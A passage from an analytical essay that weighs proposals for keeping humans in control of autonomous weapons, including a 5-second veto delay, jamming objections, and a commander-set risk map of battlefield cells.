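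This defence of the five-second minimum is reasonable for one operator with one recommendation. It is harder to reconcile with ARI's account of the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot operator had less than 10 seconds and could not override the system in that time. The companion article concedes that 5 seconds would not have solved that problem and argues only that the minimum could make a solution possible.

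ARI accepts the military objection that a 5-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons without a delay. It replies that the disadvantage would be small, because American systems already have delays in data and communications. That seems right for most ground targets, since a truck at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 55 metres in 5 seconds. The objection is stronger against the rules that would ensure that every target is reviewed. In two minutes the same truck covers 1.3 kilometres, and the defenders have had warning since the first strike.

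A second objection is that a delay presupposes a working radio link. Michael Carey, a civilian who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has undermined human approval of each attack. Jamming routinely cuts the operator's link, and where the link survives, operators report facing more engagements than they can meaningfully review. He argues that approving a machine's targets in seconds is often just a formal endorsement of the machine's judgement. If the operator had only a veto, a jammed drone would wait 5 seconds, receive no veto and attack, and it would still have met the minimum delay. If the drone held fire by default, the enemy could prevent the attack by jamming the link.

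In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) would put the human decision earlier. He argues that policy shouldn't fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and that planning by a trained and certified staff can supply the judgement the law requires. He also prefers restrictions fitted to each operation over sweeping ones. A single delay for every mission would be sweeping, although the proposed waiver would make it less rigid.

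Carey instead proposes a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a drone may use there and until when. Each drone would store these limits, so they would work without a radio link. One decision could then cover 12 targets before any drone announced an attack, and no burst of announcements would form. But if an ambulance drove into a low-risk cell after the commander had rated it, nobody would review an attack on the ambulance.

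The ratings would also need their own queue. Carey admits that keeping them correct as the battle moves is "the real work". If an officer needed ten minutes to rate a cell and each rating lasted an hour, one officer could keep six cells current. A seventh cell's rating would lapse, and under his scheme the drones there would drop to their most restrictive mode.
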